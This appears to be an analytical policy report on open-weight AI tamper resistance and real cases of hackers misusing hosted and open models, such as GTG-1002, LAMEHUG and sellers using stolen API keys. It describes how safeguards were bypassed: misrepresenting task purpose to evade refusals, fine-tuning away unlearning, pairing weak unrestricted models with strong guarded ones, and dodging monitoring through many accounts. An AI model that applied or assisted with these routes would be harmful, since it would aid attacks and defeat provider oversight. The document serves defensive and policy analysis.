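Few people want a model with its knowledge of pathogens restored, so *p* would be much lower in that case, and a smaller cost might be enough to keep a copy from appearing.

A free copy is also of little use to someone who cannot run it. According to Tom's Hardware, running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take enormous computing power. About two-fifths of the modified models that Garcia's team found had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for laptops and home computers. Casual users of the largest models depend on someone else to host an altered copy, and it is easier to find and shut down a host than to find and remove a file.

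### Safety tests in later releases

Few open releases since gpt-oss have come with comparable tests. Özcan and her co-authors noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published no similar evaluations for the models they released soon afterwards. The Actualno article cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The count covers several years and includes many models that are probably too weak to need such tests, so it may make current practice look worse than it is.

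Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, came closest to repeating OpenAI's exercise. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company tested its model Inkling internally, gave four outside organisations early access and ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst case. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's ease of use and customisation could make harmful abilities more accessible, which Wallace's team had left out. But it calls removing dangerous abilities an active research question and does not claim an established solution.

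Other companies have changed how they release models or what the models can do. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened a hosted version, and published the weights last. The delay gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make tampering harder once the weights are out. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks. The protection this gives depends on how much fine-tuning is needed to restore that ability.

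According to 刘, DeepSeek will test every model without the filters that protect its hosted service before publishing it. This is a weaker test than OpenAI's unless DeepSeek also fine-tunes the model to do harm. None of these developers has claimed that its safeguards would survive determined tampering. Tse and colleagues say that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes attackers can make. They cite work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

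### A developer that hardens its model alone

With so little adoption, any developer that made tampering much harder would probably be the only one for a while, since no shared standard obliges others to follow. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Attackers could then move to unprotected models, as car thieves moved to Chryslers when General Motors fitted immobilisers.

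DeepSeek's three levels help show when it is worthwhile for a developer to harden its model alone. An L1 model is weaker than something already public, so hardening it would protect almost nothing. At L2 or L3, the safeguard denies attackers whatever lead the model has over the best unprotected alternative, until another developer catches up. That lead was small and lasted only weeks for gpt-oss, but it was large for GLM-5.3, since the other open models in Anthropic's comparison failed completely on one of the hacking tests.

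Even for GLM-5.3, tamper resistance would have solved only part of the problem, because Anthropic got the unaltered model to take part in harmful tasks in 64 per cent of runs with one method and 92 per cent with another. The model would also have had to keep refusing harmful requests from determined users who had not altered it.

Most of the benefit of hardening goes to the public, as with LoJack, but the developer could also gain if tamper resistance let it publish a model it would otherwise have to hold back. OpenAI's method doesn't currently count tamper resistance in a model's favor, because its testers assume that attackers will remove the refusals. If a developer could show that undoing a safeguard would cost more than the millions of dollars that Wallace's team allowed their attacker to spend, it would have a case for releasing a stronger model. But it would be relying on the safeguard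 to last. If someone found a cheap way to remove it a year later, the stronger model would already be public, and the next release would be compared against it.

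## The AI models that criminals and state-backed hackers have used

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what attackers could do with an altered open model. In the best-documented cases from published investigations of real attacks, hackers used a model that someone else hosted, without altering its weights. Most of this evidence comes from the companies that host the models, so it covers some routes far better than others.

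### Spies on an American company's service

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group used Claude Code, a hosted tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands and write programs. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

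GTG-1002 could not tamper with Claude because it never had the weights. Its operators got past the model's refusals by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic closed accounts over the next ten days as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

Claude's help was fast but unreliable. Its results included logins that did not work and supposed discoveries that were already public, so the operators had to check them. The group had written little software of its own beyond the code that connected Claude to freely available hacking tools.

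GTG-1002 accepted the risk that a foreign provider would see its work, perhaps because it expected to go unnoticed for long enough, or because it would lose little more than some accounts if discovered.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation that matches public descriptions of the group Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose operators were undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations.

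### An open model that nobody altered

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The attackers emailed it to government officials from an account they had taken over. LAMEHUG sent built-in written descriptions of its tasks to an AI model, which returned commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, from Ukraine's state cybersecurity agency, SSSCIP, reports that CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

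The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba trained for programming. LAMEHUG reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service, according to The Hacker News (2025) and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. The attackers could have downloaded the model and removed its refusals, but they had little reason to. The model probably didn't refuse their requests, because asking for a command that lists a computer's files looks like ordinary system administration.

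The model's size helps explain why the attackers used a hosted copy. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes, far too much to hide in an email attachment, so the malware had to call a model somewhere else. Using Hugging Face saved the group from running a server, but it made the group depend on a company that could see the requests and close the account.

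Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identified a wider move that year towards malware that uses AI while it runs. In February 2026 Google described another example, HONESTCUE, which used Google's hosted model, Gemini, to write code for the next stage of an attack. Google says it disables the accounts and projects of people who misuse Gemini this way.

### Criminal chatbots and stolen keys

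Criminals also sell AI services to one another. One such service, Xanthorox, is advertised as private and self-hosted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google found that it relied on commercial hosted models whose refusals the seller had bypassed. In 2025 the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich had also reported criminal chatbots built on other companies' models. Buyers who pay for privacy may therefore be sending their requests to the AI companies they want to avoid, though those companies would probably see the seller's account rather than the buyer's.

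Some sellers deceive their customers. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. The choice model assumes that attackers know which route they are taking, but some in this market evidently don't.

People with little technical skill have used hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI.

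More experienced criminals have used hosted models at other people's expense by stealing API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account. In the cases that Anthropic investigated in 2026, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

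None of the attackers in these cases needed to tamper with a model.

| Case | Attacker tier | Model | Who could see the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | State programme | Claude | Anthropic |
| Russian espionage operation, 2026 | State programme | Claude | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, 2026 | Between small group and state programme | Claude | Anthropic |
| LAMEHUG | State programme, with moderate confidence | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model | Hugging Face |
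| HONESTCUE | Not established | Gemini | Google |
| Xanthorox | Criminal seller with buyers of unknown tier | Commercial hosted models | The companies behind those models |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Criminal with a casual user's skills | Claude | Anthropic |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Organised criminals | Claude, partly on stolen keys | Anthropic, under the victim's name |
| French-speaking activist | Committed individual | Claude, on stolen keys | Anthropic, under the victims' names |

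### Local use leaves no record

The table can't show how often hackers use altered open models, because no company receives the requests when someone runs a model on their own computer. Anthropic acknowledges that it can investigate only its own customers. It suspects that attackers use other leading models in similar ways to GTG-1002, but it has no direct evidence.

Suppose 1,000 hackers use AI. If half run open models on their own computers and providers of hosted models catch 30 per cent of the rest, the providers will report 150 cases. If all 1,000 use hosted models and providers catch 15 per cent, they will also report 150 cases. We therefore can't use these reports to work out how many attackers tamper with open models or how many have switched routes.

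Larger collections have the same problem. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. An important source was Google's record of how known state-backed groups had used Gemini. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out people whom Anthropic banned early or who revealed little. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

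Investigators who start from the victim could in principle find any kind of model. CERT-UA found LAMEHUG this way, the only case in the table that involved an open model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on Gemini. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a summary of that research, reports the first known case of a criminal using an attack that Google believes was developed with AI help and that exploits a previously unknown software flaw.

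Investigators usually can't tell from finished malware which model helped write it. They could trace the model behind LAMEHUG because the malware contacted it during the attack. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that most public reports describe only the final damage of an attack, which hides what the AI contributed. If a group wrote its code with an altered model on its own computers and then attacked without using it, investigators would probably never learn about the model.

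The law firm Mishcon de Reya also notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If so, the people Anthropic catches are on average less careful than the ones it misses.

### What makes a hosted model worth the risk

Hosted models are more capable than open ones, but their lead is only a few months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best hosted ones. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks. If that lag had applied a year earlier, then between January and April 2026 open models would have matched the Claude model that GTG-1002 used in September 2025.

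By then, an open model was capable enough for a group to repeat GTG-1002's campaign. Yet Anthropic kept finding hackers on its service until August. They may have wanted the newest abilities, since a few months' lead can matter when defenders are improving too. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. None of them worked, but the effort suggests that some criminals value such a lead highly.

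Convenience probably matters as well. Guru and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code. An attacker who downloads an open model gets only the weights and must still find or build the software that lets the model carry out long tasks. Free versions of such software are spreading, and several of the groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used them, so Claude Code's advantage in convenience is likely to shrink.

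Attackers' skill seems to make less difference than one might expect. In Guru's data, technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of an attacker's risk score. Attackers who can't set up a model can still do considerable damage through a hosted service. If tampering became harder, the least skilled hackers would lose a route that many of them probably don't use, except when they download uncensored variants that others have made.

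Hosted services are the cheaper way to use large models, because running the biggest open models takes expensive equipment, while a hosted service charges only for what a customer uses. A stolen key removes even that cost and hides the attacker, because the provider sees the owner's name. The activist mixed his requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners, which made them harder to pick out.

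The choice model adds *p* × *L* to the cost of using a hosted model, where *p* is the chance that the provider catches the attacker and cuts off access, and *L* is what the attacker then loses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hosted model is worth $60,000 to an attacker, an open one is worth $40,000, and the two cost the same to use. The attacker will choose the hosted model as long as *p* × *L*, the chance of detection times the resulting loss, is below $20,000. For a state-backed group whose members are safe from arrest, *L* might be $5,000 for new accounts and some rebuilt software, so the group would choose the hosted model even if detection were certain. For someone planning an attack in their own country, *L* includes prison. If they value that loss at $500,000, they will choose the open model once the chance of detection exceeds 4 per cent. A provider that acts early also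 reduces the value of the hosted model by stopping the work before it is finished.

This may be why the spies in Anthropic's reports took risks that a domestic terrorist would probably avoid. Small violent groups don't appear in these hacking cases, but that is poor evidence that they don't use AI, since they have the most reason to stay away from a monitored service.

Losing access to a model can also be a minor nuisance. A man in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce fake political news went through 29 accounts. Access to Claude from Iran is blocked, but people working for Iranian propaganda institutions got in using foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. They revealed who they were by naming their employers in conversation.

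### Moving into view and out of it

When tampering becomes too expensive, some attackers will try a hosted model instead, where the provider has a chance to stop them. Suppose an attack with an open model does one unit of harm and an attack with a stronger hosted model does 1.5. If the provider stops 60 per cent of attackers before they do any harm, switching cuts the average harm to 0.6, a 40 per cent reduction. If it stops fewer than a third, switching increases the average harm. A provider that eventually catches most attackers may still stop far fewer in time. GTG-1002, for example, had broken into several organisations before Anthropic shut it out.

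This calculation leaves out some benefits of detection. Anthropic warned organisations targeted by GTG-1002 and used the case to improve its monitoring. When attackers run an open model privately, its developer can't see the misuse or warn the targets.

Now suppose that the hosted provider tightens its rules and the same attackers move to an open model. The average harm rises by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 1, but the provider sees less misuse of its own service and could easily conclude that the new rules reduced harm. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, but it has no way of knowing whether the group stopped, moved to another company or began running an open model itself.

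Tamper resistance and monitoring can therefore strengthen each other. Banning a hacker from a hosted service achieves more if the open models they could use instead are hard to misuse. Making open models harder to tamper with also achieves more if the hosted services attackers switch to are well monitored. A company that hosts uncensored open models for paying customers weakens both defenses, because its users don't need the skill to tamper with a model or the equipment to run one, and it has no rules against most of what they ask for.

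Hugging Face could see LAMEHUG's operators even though they used an open model, because Hugging Face ran it for them. Attackers who rent an open model from a service that keeps records are easier to find than those who run one on their own equipment.

### Using a weak model and a strong one together

Attackers can also combine routes instead of choosing one. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that a weak model without refusals and a strong model with safeguards could together answer hard, dangerous questions that the weak one could not answer alone and the strong one usually refused. When attackers combine the two routes, the routes are complements, like some of the terrorist methods that Enders and Sandler studied, so making one harder reduces the use of both.

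Suppose an attacker values the weak model alone at $10,000, the hosted model alone at $5,000 because it refuses so much, and the two together at $60,000. Using the hosted model has an expected cost of $8,000 from possible detection. The attacker will use both. If every unguarded model cost more than $52,000 to obtain, the attacker would use neither, and tamper resistance would have reduced misuse of a hosted service that the open models' developers don't control.

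That is unlikely to happen, because the weak model can be an old one, and old models without effective safeguards are free. Hardening the newest open models would therefore have little effect on this kind of misuse. The hosted provider has more influence, because if better monitoring raised the expected cost of detection above $50,000, the attacker would fall back on the weak model alone, which is worth a sixth as much.

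In some of the 2026 cases, people used more than one model, though not in this particular combination, and each provider saw only part of the work. The French-speaking activist compared findings from several AI models. The man in Bangladesh had Claude write descriptions of pictures, which Anthropic thinks he gave to another company's model because Claude could not make images.

Brown's team suggests that providers look for patterns across all of a user's requests over time, since each request may seem harmless by itself. This method did better than checking requests one at a time, but it only works if the provider can tell that the requests come from the same person. Someone with 29 accounts or a supply of stolen keys can look like many people. After the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic expected the man to come back under new accounts, so it built detection around how the operation behaved.
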